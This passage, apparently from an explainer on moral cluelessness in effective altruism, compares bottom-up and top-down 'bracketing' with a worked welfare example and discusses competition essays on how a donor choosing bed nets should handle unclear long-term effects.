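| Cai | −8 | +12 |
| **Total** | **+3** | **+3** |

Under bottom-up bracketing, the agent considers each person separately. Only the effect on Ann is clear, so the agent should choose B. Under top-down bracketing, the agent considers the largest group whose total is clear. All three people together gain 3 points, so the agent should choose A.

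*Bottom-up bracketing*, by an entrant using the name Impartial Partially, shared second prize with Vinding's essay. According to DiGiovanni's summary, which Aldred and Tremlett include, its main argument is that altruistic reasons come from individual people. Ann has a clear complaint against A, and nobody has one against B. This is a reasonable defence of B for someone who cares about complaints, but an agent that wants the most total welfare knows that A is better.

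Bottom-up bracketing may not help the donor much either. DiGiovanni notes in his comments on the essay that a gift of bed nets could be good for some people in the distant future and bad for others. If the donor can identify people in both groups but can't compare the benefits with the harms, the overall result is unclear again.

The donor could also divide the effects differently. They could count only the lives that bed nets save, or only a small increase in the risk of human extinction, which would mean setting aside those lives. Without a reason to prefer one division, bracketing can support opposite choices.

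Relying on other moral values instead faces a similar difficulty. *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett, 2026) quotes a judge who points out that any plausible moral view should favour saving two drowning children over one, other things being equal. Anyone who suspends judgment about total consequences still has to explain why the number of children matters, without appealing to the distant effects of saving them.

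Bracketing changes which consequences count as reasons but doesn't improve the donor's estimate of what the missing hypotheses contain. A donor who adopts it must therefore give up the original aim of choosing what is best overall. A donor who trusts their best guesses keeps that aim but needs evidence that the guesses are reliable. DiGiovanni argues that the two replies also lead to different choices. Donors who bracket should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits, such as bed nets, while those who trust their best guesses should take account of as many distant effects as they can, however strange.
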